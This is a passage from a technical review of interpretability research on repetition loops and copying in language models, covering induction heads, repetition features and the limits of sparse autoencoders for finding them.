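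In Qwen3-8B, the activation of one such feature rose sharply around the point where a loop began and stayed high, but it remained near zero in a normal response. In steering experiments, amplifying the features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition on prompts that tended to produce loops.

The same features were also strongly active when a user asked the model to repeat a question, and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team had expected harmless repetition to involve different features, but these seem to detect repetition in general. To stop its models from switching unexpectedly between languages, the team had trained them to keep certain language features inactive. Doing the same with the repetition features could have damaged the model's ability to repeat text on request.

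Instead, the team used the features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards. Endless loops are rare, so ordinary training seldom produces one to penalise. The team therefore amplified the repetition features while generating one of the answers to each question, so that at least one would usually loop. An earlier attempt to steer the model towards better answers had failed because steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and made the text less fluent, but fluency doesn't matter in an answer that the model is supposed to avoid.

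The tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 10,000 prompts not used in training. In all three models, the share of looping responses fell sharply early in training and ended very low. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The side effects on other abilities were mixed. The table shows the percentage-point change in score from the model before reinforcement learning.

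| Test | Training | 1.7B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual school mathematics | Ordinary | −0.32 | +0.84 | +1.08 |
| | With steered loops | +5.56 | +2.28 | +5.84 |
| Following instructions | Ordinary | −2.19 | −0.62 | +0.31 |
| | With steered loops | −1.88 | −2.08 | −0.73 |

This is a practical success, but it is weak evidence about what causes loops. The model learns from the looping text and its low reward, so looping text produced another way might work as well. The team reports no comparison with, for example, answers that have one sentence pasted in repeatedly.

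### From amplification to cause

If a feature causes the loops seen in practice, it should be active during them, and removing it should prevent more of them than removing an ordinary feature. Yao and colleagues don't measure whether their features are active during spontaneous loops. *Qwen-Scope* does, and its suppression experiment shows that the features help keep repetition going, which is much better evidence than amplification alone.

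In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active after a loop begins, by comparing their activity in the 30 tokens before and after that point in 1,000 looping texts per model. Amplifying these neurons produced more loops than amplifying random ones, but amplifying random neurons also produced many loops, which Hiraoka and Inui attribute to unstable internal states. Amplification experiments therefore need a control. Switching the repetition neurons off removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, so most loops didn't depend on them.

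In one of their examples, when they amplified the neurons, the model finished its sentence and then repeated text from before the intervention. That suggests copying, unlike the string of "period" from Gemma.

A feature that becomes active once a text repeats may keep a loop going without having started it. Mahaut and Franzon studied this difference by producing the same loops in two ways. In the natural condition, the loop followed ordinary text. In the copying condition, the prompt contained the looping passage twice, so the model only had to continue the pattern. For each attention head, they estimated whether its output favoured the next token of the loop or the most likely alternative.

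Two heads of Pythia-1.4B, 4.4 and 9.9, favoured the loop in both conditions, but in the natural condition they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the text already contained two copies of the passage. Head 8.12 favoured the loop only in the natural condition, and head 10.2 only in the copying condition. The model was confident about the natural loop from the beginning, but became confident in the copying condition only as the repetitions added up. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop may begin in some other way and then activate the copying mechanism. They didn't remove any heads to test how they affect the output, so this remains a hypothesis.

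*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar split. Copying loops depend on a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers that develops late in training. Natural loops appear very early, and the attention weights collapse onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. If so, induction features could explain what keeps many loops going but not what starts them.

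Training data may matter as well. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), some researchers trace loops to repetition in the training text and others to the trained network, and the question is unsettled. Both explanations can be right, since the training text also affects which copying circuits a model develops.

### Do these features overlap with induction features?

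There is no direct evidence either way. Neither Yao and colleagues nor *Qwen-Scope* traces repetition features to induction heads or compares them with induction features.

The Qwen team's selection method doesn't settle whether its features detect repetition or predict the next token. In the loop A B C A B C, the feature "B is next by induction" is inactive on the first A and active on the second, so it would show the increase that the team looked for. Kissane and colleagues used nearly the same contrast to find induction features. But this feature would be active only on A, while the feature in Qwen3-8B stayed high throughout the loop, which fits a feature that detects repetition better than one that predicts a particular token.

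The closest evidence concerns attention heads and neurons rather than sparse autoencoder features. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B generate 100 looping texts, then removed parts of the model at the point where each loop began. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (31 of 1,024) sharply reduced the loops. Removing random heads also reduced them somewhat, and removing a larger share of the induction heads brought some loops back. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers reduced loops by up to 40%.

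Doan and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise patterns such as X H X H from ten examples. Removing the induction heads lowered recall (the share of real patterns that the model identified) by 53 to 77 percentage points. Switching off the late repetition neurons lowered it by 38 to 68 points, and doing both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. They infer a cascade, in which the induction heads detect a repeat and then activate the neurons. But in a strict cascade, removing the heads would silence the neurons, so switching off both would do no extra damage. The result fits a cascade only if the remaining heads still passed on some of the signal, and it fits equally well with two partly separate routes.

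Neurons in the middle layers may be a better target for preventing loops. Switching them off reduced repetition while lowering recall on the pattern tasks by at most 7 points.

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that induction heads drive loops by dominating the model's output, leaving other heads little influence on it. One author withdrew the paper in December 2025, though the 2026 survey still presents its theory.

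Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers where repetition neurons and induction heads are most common. In Gemma-2B, the two groups shared two peaks, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 and repetition neurons in the last layer, 18. In Pythia and Llama models, they found no strong match. These mismatches are weak evidence against a close connection, because a neuron can depend on a head several layers earlier.

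One result does involve an induction feature. Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with 50,000 directions and measured how the resulting text changed the activations of features in layer 12. One of these, the induction feature, is active on repeated patterns and on about 27% of all tokens. The part of the change that didn't depend on the direction was −0.41 for this feature. So moderate steering doesn't generally produce text with more repeated patterns, at least within the 32 tokens they generated. The result doesn't cover the stronger steering that causes loops.

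A direct test would be fairly easy, because the Qwen-Scope SAEs are public. A researcher could record each repetition feature's activations on repeated random tokens, as Kissane and colleagues did for "board". In the second copy, a feature that detects repetition would be active on most of the tokens, while an induction feature would be active only just before the token it predicts. A feature that stays inactive but still causes loops when amplified would resemble Gemma's feature for periods of time. The researcher could then remove the active features and see whether the model can still copy the sequence.

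## How do the dictionary's size and training change what is found?

A researcher can find a repetition feature only if the dictionary contains one. Whether it does depends on how many features the dictionary has, how many are active on each token, the training text and the random values from which training starts.

### More tokens than features

The GELU-2L dictionary has only 16,384 features, too few for each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens to have its own copying feature. Even if each of the 450 induction features found among the 586 candidates were for a different token, they would cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. The copying of other tokens must be represented in the dictionary in some other form, or be part of the reconstruction error.

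Kissane and colleagues expect a missing feature to appear as a combination of other features. In an invented example, the dictionary has no feature for copying "boat", and the direction for "boat" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of the features for "ship" and "coat", which are perpendicular to each other. The closest reconstruction activates both features at 0.6 and captures 0.36 + 0.36 = 72% of the squared length. Someone who read the weaker activations of the "ship" feature would find texts that copy "boat", and might wrongly conclude that the model mixes the two.

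Common tokens are probably the most likely to get their own features. In an experiment described in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Dictionaries with 3,200 features explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

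A wider dictionary captures information that a smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues added features from a large dictionary to a smaller one for the same activations. The features with no close match in the smaller dictionary lowered its squared error by about 10%. But Kissane and colleagues warn that larger models may need extremely wide SAEs if they have many families with one feature per token. Ten such families with a vocabulary of 50,000 would take up half a million features.

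A feature can also be missing when the dictionary has room for it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied GPT-2 Small's name-copying task. They labelled each prompt with the repeated name, the other name (the correct answer) and the order of the two. They used these labels to build a supervised dictionary as a reference for what an SAE might find. In this dictionary, the feature for a name is the average activation on prompts with that name, minus the average over all prompts.

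In the queries of name mover head 10.0, removing the features for the answer changed the output about as much as removing those for the repeated name. But over a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned clear features for the answer and few for the repeated name. The supervised features for the answer were slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the answer's part of the activations, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. They call this effect feature occlusion. An SAE could miss an induction head's output in the same way if another head in the layer writes something slightly larger on the same tokens.

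### One job, several features

One problem with adding features is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for words beginning with L in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one for capital L and one for lower-case l. Such a split does little harm because both features are easy to label. The single-capital-letter induction feature that Ge and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small could similarly split into 26 features, one for each letter.

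Other splits are harder to interpret. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs split the order of the two names in head 10.0's queries across ten or more features, although the order has only two possible values. Each feature was active on its own small set of prompts and had no clear meaning. Features from different random seeds and training sets were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting can't fully explain the split.

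The effect also appeared with artificial activations that form two round clusters, for which two features should be enough. With enough features, a dictionary of random directions had a lower training loss than the two-feature dictionary, whatever the weight of the sparsity penalty and however much training data there was. The number of features a dictionary has for copying "board" is therefore poor evidence of how many kinds of repetition the model distinguishes. Researchers would also need to show that the features have different effects.

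One 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, may avoid this dependence on dictionary size by splitting up the model's weights instead of its activations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They varied the number of components allowed from half to four times the number in their main experiment, and the model's decomposition used about 6,500 to 7,000 each time. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew with the dictionary.

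This method could suit copying well. Each head in GELU-2L passes everything it copies through 64 numbers, so however many tokens the head can copy, its OV circuit is a sum of at most 64 pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. But the method isn't yet reliable. Bushnaq and colleagues could still change a model's output drastically by removing carefully chosen combinations of components that the method had marked as unimportant.

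### When a specific feature silences a general one

Splitting divides a concept among several features. In absorption, a feature seems to cover the whole concept but is inactive on some of its cases. Absorption occurs when one feature is active only if a more general one is too.

Suppose an attention layer writes a direction $\mathbf{r}$ whenever the text is repeating, and adds a direction $\mathbf{b}$ if "board" is next in the repeat. The two directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Since "board" can be next in the repeat only when the text is repeating, $\mathbf{b}$ never appears without $\mathbf{r}$. A dictionary with two features can reconstruct these activations perfectly in two ways.

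| Text at the current token | Activation | Separate features | Absorbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not repeating | 0 | none | none |
| Repeating, another token next | $\mathbf{r}$ | "repeating" at 1 | "repeating" at 1 |
| Repeating, "board" next | $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b}$ | "repeating" at 1, "board" at 1 | "board" at 1.41 |

In the absorbed version, the encoder direction of the "repeating" feature is $\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{b}$, so the feature is inactive when "board" is next. The decoder direction of the "board" feature is $(\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$, so this feature alone supplies both parts. The reconstruction is equally good, but the total activation on these tokens falls from 2 to 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favours the version with the misleading "repeating" feature.

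The penalty also falls steadily as the separate features change into the absorbed ones. Halfway, "repeating" is active at 0.5 and "board" at 1.12, for a total of 1.62. Training could therefore make this change without increasing the loss at any step.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained SAEs on artificial data with four features. The SAE learned all four correctly when they were active independently, but when one was active only alongside another, more general feature, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

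Their best evidence from a real model concerns spelling. An SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that is active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short". A feature specific to "short" is active instead. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's does, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing it made little difference once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

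They found absorption in all the SAEs they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They consider their measure conservative because it counts a case only if one absorbing feature has a much larger effect than the others. However, their experiments on real models cover only spelling, and they set the measure's thresholds by hand.

Applied to copying, the toy example suggests that if a dictionary has induction features for many common tokens, a general repetition feature might be active only when the next token doesn't have its own feature. Its most strongly activating texts would still be full of repetition, so a researcher would label it "the text is repeating" and miss the repeated tokens on which it is inactive. The Qwen feature that stayed strongly active throughout a loop doesn't seem to have this problem.

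Absorption would also change what ablation measures. Removing a "board" feature that has absorbed $\mathbf{r}$ also removes the general repetition signal, so later layers might respond to the loss of either one. Similar decoder directions among induction features for different tokens may be a sign of absorption. If "board" and "card" have both absorbed $\mathbf{r}$, their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whereas two random directions in the 64 dimensions of one head would typically have about 0.1. Related tokens can also have similar directions, so this is only a reason to look more closely.

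The most successful remedy so far is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its features are in a fixed order, and training requires the first group to rebuild the activation alone, a larger group that includes the first to do the same, and so on. If "repeating" is in the first group and "board" is not, "board" can't supply $\mathbf{r}$ to the first group's reconstruction, so silencing "repeating" would make that reconstruction worse.

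SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared over 200 dictionaries of seven types. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 features worsened absorption in every type except Matryoshka. But the benefit of the Matryoshka design depends on the data having a hierarchy of features. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where all directions were independent and equally frequent, a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03% of them, while a standard TopK SAE (which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features) recovered 99.9%. Induction features probably do form a hierarchy, so the Matryoshka design is a sensible choice for them, but neither study tested it on copying.

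### How many features should be active?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the number of active features, has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low corrupts the features the autoencoder learns. Researchers usually choose L0 by preference, since fewer active features give simpler explanations and more give better reconstructions.

Their simplest artificial model has five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so on average two are active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. If the first feature tended to occur with the other four, the SAE's versions of those four each came to include part of it. If the first feature tended not to occur with them, they came to include a negative component of it. When an SAE can't activate every feature that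 is present, adding part of a missing feature to the ones it usually occurs with lowers the average error.

Reconstruction error is therefore lower for the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with a correct dictionary in a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, allowing each only 5 active features. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed features, but many of the other features were still correct.

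In the copying example, "repeating" is active whenever "board" is, so too low an L0 would mix part of $\mathbf{r}$ into the "board" feature, much as absorption does. Mixing between copying features for different tokens should be a smaller problem because their correlation is weak. Two of them are rarely active together, but if each is active on one token in a thousand, their correlation is only about −0.001.

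To find a suitable L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train several SAEs and measure how similar their decoder directions are on average. With $h$ features,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \rvert.$$

Mixed features share components, which raises this number. In the artificial models, it was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use a few features to detect concepts also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

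However, the measure is better at ruling out a bad value than at finding the best one, because its curve can be nearly flat over a wide range. The best value also depends on the features sought. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

Kissane and colleagues generally aimed for an L0 of about 20 because earlier work on another kind of layer had done so, and they acknowledge that the right target is unclear. They didn't choose 20 by checking for mixed features, though a value of 200 for a much larger model doesn't show that 20 is too low for one attention layer of GPT-2 Small. When the right L0 is uncertain, it is safer to start high. In the artificial models, SAEs recovered the right features when training began with too high an L0 and lowered it to the correct value,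 but they didn't fully recover when it began too low.

L0 is also a poor measure of how complicated an explanation is, because it counts weak and unimportant features the same as important ones. In Farrell's Dursley example, one of about a hundred active features accounted for most of the prediction. For a particular instance of copying, the number of features needed to preserve the prediction is more informative.

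### Would another training run find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same L0.

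The result can look very different for smaller dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Leask and colleagues trained a dictionary of 3,072 features and found a close match for 94% of them in a second run. The two studies also differ in other ways, so size may not be the only reason.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For every feature in one run, they counted how many other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but a large group reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

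The unrepeatable features were active less than half as often as the repeatable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. They also mattered much less. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing repeatable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unrepeatable ones to make up for their rarity.

As a group, the unrepeatable features occupied nearly the same region of activation space in each run, so their failure to repeat doesn't mean they are noise. For example, three features in one SAE could point along three perpendicular axes. Three features in another SAE could span the same space along different perpendicular axes, (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between a feature of one SAE and a feature of the other is 0.67, so none of the three counts as a match.

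Induction features might change from one SAE training run to another. In GELU-2L, everything head 1.6 copies has to fit into 64 numbers, so the directions for 50,000 tokens must overlap heavily, and an SAE could divide that space in many ways. Two teams trained separate SAEs on GPT-2 Small and both found a family of induction features, which suggests that the family is repeatable, but not that a particular member, such as the feature for "board" in GELU-2L, would reappear. Kissane and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which gives more repeatable features, but the only way to check for a particular feature is to train a second SAE and search again.

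As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and briefly trained a new SAE initialized with the most repeatable ones. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and was competitive on SAEBench. But further training made some features less repeatable, so unrepeatable directions can be useful for reconstruction. The method might also discard induction features for rare tokens, because unrepeatable features tend to be rare.

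### Are features basic units?

Even a repeatable feature may combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from only 2,304 features. With about four features active per direction, it explained 55% of the variation between the directions. Chanin and colleagues give the example of an "Einstein" feature that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

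By the same logic, the feature "'board' is next by induction" could combine "the next token comes from a repeat" with "board". The sparsity penalty favours one combined feature over two separate ones, whether or not the model treats the combination as a unit. However, the second SAE describes the dictionary's weights, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the simpler parts. A researcher could test this for copying by changing only the part that the "board" feature shares with other induction features and checking whether the model still copies.

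### Features in an untrained model

Heap and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on randomly initialised transformers. As Gerasimov and colleagues summarise the result, these SAEs can still yield features with plausible automatic labels. Some patterns in the text survive even random processing, so finding convincing features in a trained model is weak evidence that the model learned something.

Tests for specific knowledge can distinguish a trained model from a randomly initialised one much more clearly than plausible feature labels can. The survey reports an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers that predict chess moves, where the researchers know the true state of the board. Dictionaries from the trained model let them reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from a randomly initialised model.

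An induction feature for "board" is active when "board" is likely to come next because it followed an earlier copy of the current token. The automatic search used by Kissane and colleagues might also accept features that only detect that "board" occurred earlier. Such features could exist even in an untrained model, because random attention heads still mix information from earlier tokens. They would be inactive on the first A before "board" and active on later ones, which is the pattern the search checks for. Running the behavioural test on an untrained copy of GELU-2L would show how often this happens. The objection doesn't apply to the "board" feature, which was active on repeated random tokens only where "board" came next.

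### What loss recovered leaves out

Replacing a layer's output with zeros may be too harsh a baseline for loss recovered, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, the loss was 3.0 nats normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 4.0 with zeros, so the SAE recovered 80%. If using the layer's average output instead of zeros gave a loss of 3.4, the SAE would recover only 50%. Makelov and colleagues used the average as their baseline, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Kissane and colleagues. Most of their web-trained SAEs recovered between 40% and 90%.

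The baseline also makes different parts of a model hard to compare. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 10 nats and using an SAE's reconstruction raises it by 0.5, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. If zeroing one attention layer raises the loss by 0.5 nats and using the reconstruction raises it by 0.1, that SAE recovers only 80%, although it increases the loss by a fifth as much as the first. Kissane and colleagues recommend reporting the raw losses with and without the SAE as well.

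Raw loss on ordinary text can still barely change when a reconstruction fails at copying. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on copying and the reconstruction adds 2 nats to the loss on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.02 nats. If zeroing the layer raises the loss by 1 nat, loss recovered falls by 2 percentage points, which is smaller than most of the differences between layers of GPT-2 Small. Measuring the loss on repeated tokens separately makes such a failure easier to detect.

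Replacing loss recovered with a newer benchmark score doesn't necessarily help. According to the survey, Chanin (2026) checked several SAEBench scores against artificial data with known features. On one of these scores, an ideal dictionary with 4,096 true features and their exact activations ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Reconstruction scores distinguished most reliably between SAEs, but they don't measure whether the features are correct.

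### Training on web text, testing on repetition

Most SAEs learn from web text, but researchers often test copying on repeated random tokens or artificial sentences. Kissane and colleagues cut all their training texts to 128 tokens, so their SAEs' training data had no examples of a model copying from further back than that.

Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with SAEs trained on the name-copying sentences. They swapped features to try to make GPT-2 Small behave as if a prompt had a different name or order. With a supervised dictionary, replacing a single feature gave the same next token as inserting the real activation from the altered prompt more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on the task could change the order, and to a small extent the answer, with two to six features. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more, and their reconstructions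 preserved the model's performance less well.

The web-trained SAEs did no better at these edits than task-trained SAEs with decoder directions fixed at random. The comparison puts the web-trained SAEs at a disadvantage, because the SAEs with random directions still learned their other weights on the task. Makelov and colleagues also did little tuning, and most of the web-trained SAEs had an L0 between 2 and 12, which may have been too low. The web-trained SAEs did have clearly labelled features for names and their order, similar to those in the task-trained SAEs. The web-trained dictionaries therefore seem to include the relevant information but spread it over too many features for precise control.

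The evidence is more encouraging for repeating random tokens than for name copying, which is a different task. Farrell's key features and the crosscoder features for Pythia-160M both largely preserved the repetition of random tokens. But these results cover small models and don't include the attention-output SAEs with the best-known induction features.

One remedy is to change the training text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cho and colleagues, who argue that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model under study. Training SAEs on text the model had generated made their features more consistent across seeds. For copying, researchers could also add repeated sequences to the training text, with gaps of different lengths between the copies, and hold some out for testing. Too many repeated sequences would make the SAE devote features to patterns that are rare in ordinary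 text, so researchers would also need to check the loss on ordinary text.

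## Do dictionaries beat simpler methods at this job?

A dictionary takes time to train and adds errors of its own, so it is worth using only where simpler methods fall short. Researchers studying copying have used dictionaries to find the attention heads that copy, explain why those heads attend where they do, and identify what they copy.

### Finding the heads that copy

The induction score is hard to beat for literal copying. It takes one run of the model on repeated random tokens and no training, and a researcher can check the result by removing the heads it identifies. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAE for GELU-2L on 2 billion tokens, and their search for induction features started from a head already identified by its induction score.

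O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, tried a much cheaper dictionary, which finds the heads involved in any task that a researcher can write examples for. It works as follows:

1. Write positive examples, which the model can complete only by doing the task, and negative examples, which look similar but have no right answer. For name copying, a positive example is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to". The negative version replaces the second "Elon" with "Andrej".
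2. Run the model on these texts and average each head's output over all positions.
3. Train one small SAE on the averages from only 10 examples. It has 200 features, fewer than the 768 numbers in each output.
4. For every head and example, record which feature is most active. This is the head's code for that example.
5. Count the codes that a head has on positive examples but never on negative ones, and rank the heads by this count.

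If a head's codes are 3, 17 and 42 on the positive examples and 3 and 9 on the negative ones, its count is 2.

O'Neill and Bui compared this ranking with three older methods on tasks whose circuits other researchers had worked out by hand. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. HISP (head importance score pruning) estimates each head's importance from gradients. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off. The score is roughly the probability that a random head from the known circuit ranks above a random head from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the better result from two ways of removing components for the older methods, and the result with the same settings on every task for the sparse codes.

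| Task | ACDC | HISP | Subnetwork probing | Sparse codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.853 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 0.783 | 0.631 | 0.811 | 0.832 |
| Copying argument names into Python documentation | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.915 |

The sparse codes clearly perform best on names. They also lead on years, but by less than the variation between training runs (0.058), and they come third on Python. They take seconds on GPT-2 Small, while ACDC takes hours.

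It is less clear that the results depend on the SAE itself. O'Neill and Bui also tried a simple method without a dictionary. They averaged each head's output over the positive examples and over the negative ones, then ranked the heads by the size of the difference. With 10 examples this did worse than the codes. With about 500 it scored roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on names and years, close to the codes, although on the Python task it got worse as they added examples. The SAE's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer examples, but a template can easily produce hundreds. On the year task, the counting step needed all 500 anyway.

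O'Neill and Bui also ran a small test on induction. The positive examples were ten random integers followed by the same ten, and the negative examples were ten random integers followed by ten others. In a two-layer model with 16 heads, they kept the highest-ranked heads, set the rest to zero and compared the output with the full model's. The outputs nearly matched once they had kept 12 to 15 heads. They take this as a sign that the method leaves out unimportant heads, but 12 is already most of the 16 heads, and they didn't compare their ranking with one based on induction score.

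The method may also be a poor fit for the two-head circuit. A previous-token head does the same thing whether or not the text repeats, so it may not produce any codes unique to the positive examples. O'Neill and Bui raise this concern about name copying, although the method did identify one previous-token head, 2.2, in that task.

The induction score underrates heads that match by rhyme or translation. Sparse codes could find them if someone first wrote rhyming examples, but one could then use the same examples to measure where each head attends, without sparse codes.

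### Explaining why a head attends

QK attribution needs a trained SAE and inherits its errors. Two methods published in 2026 need no SAE.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* starts from the head's weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction on one side and one direction on the other. For the QK circuit this is

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, \mathbf{u}_k \mathbf{v}_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (\mathbf{u}_k^\top x_i)(\mathbf{v}_k^\top x_j).$$

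The $\mathbf{u}_k$ and $\mathbf{v}_k$ are the singular vectors, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of each piece. For a head in GPT-2 Small, the attention score $s_{ij}$ is exactly a sum of at most 64 terms. QK attribution can involve thousands of feature pairs plus the error terms.

This is useful only if the singular vectors mean something, and there is no obvious reason they should. The paper looks for a reason in a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. An attention head learns to attend when one particular feature is present at the query and another at the key. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. This happens because the score has to be high for this pair and low for every other pair, so training pushes the matrix to read these two directions and ignore the rest. With 100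 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the paper tests a consequence of the idea that singular vectors match features. If they do, and only a few features make a head attend to a token, then a few terms should account for the attention. The paper measures this on the token's score minus the average score of the other positions, rather than on the raw score, because the softmax compares positions. In Pythia-160M, on name-copying prompts, one to four terms were typically enough, and the number fell over training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so a few very large singular values can't explain it by themselves. Most of the GPT-2 heads examined also needed few terms.

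But the count can make attention look simpler than it is, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If a head's terms are 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4. The first term alone exceeds that, so the count is 1 even though all four terms matter.

Literal induction is also a hard case for this method. The toy result holds most cleanly when a head has fewer features to detect than dimensions, but an induction head has to match any of about 50,000 tokens using 64 dimensions. When features outnumbered dimensions in the toy model, some features shared singular vectors, although most singular vectors still matched a feature. In a real induction head, one singular vector would probably respond to many unrelated tokens, and the match on any one token would probably be spread over many terms.

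*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts from a guess about what the head matches. For many queries $\mathbf{q}$, the researcher collects one key $\mathbf{k}^+$ that matches the query in the guessed respect and one key $\mathbf{k}^-$ that doesn't, keeping everything else the same, and computes

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\,\mathbf{k}^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\,\mathbf{k}^{-\top}].$$

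Suppose each query and key has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 and marks a category, and the second is unrelated. A key matches a query if their first numbers are equal. The product of the first numbers averages 1 for matching pairs and −1 for the rest, a difference of 2. The other products have the same average in both groups, so their differences are 0. The matrix of these differences, $\Delta C$, has a 2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, which shows that the head matches categories along the first number. In a real head, the singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions used for matching, and the number of large singular values shows how many there are.

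The paper applies this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick items of a requested category, such as fruit, out of a list. Each of five categories corresponded to one direction. Swapping two tokens' keys along those five directions moved much more attention from one token to the other than swapping along five random directions did, but some of the attention stayed where it was, so the heads also use something else.

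A second example is closer to induction. The prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with the question "Which box is the jam in?" Some heads find the box partly by the object's identity and partly by its place in the list. Matching by identity took nine or ten dimensions, and matching by order took two or three. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The method also splits each attention score into an identity part, an order part and an unexplained remainder.

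Matching by identity is much like what an induction head does, since the query encodes "jam" and the key at the box label encodes that "jam" came before. The number of dimensions didn't seem to depend on how many objects the researchers used. An SAE might well give each object a separate feature, as Farrell's key features did for common tokens. A single space of about ten dimensions is a shorter description of how the head matches than thousands of features.

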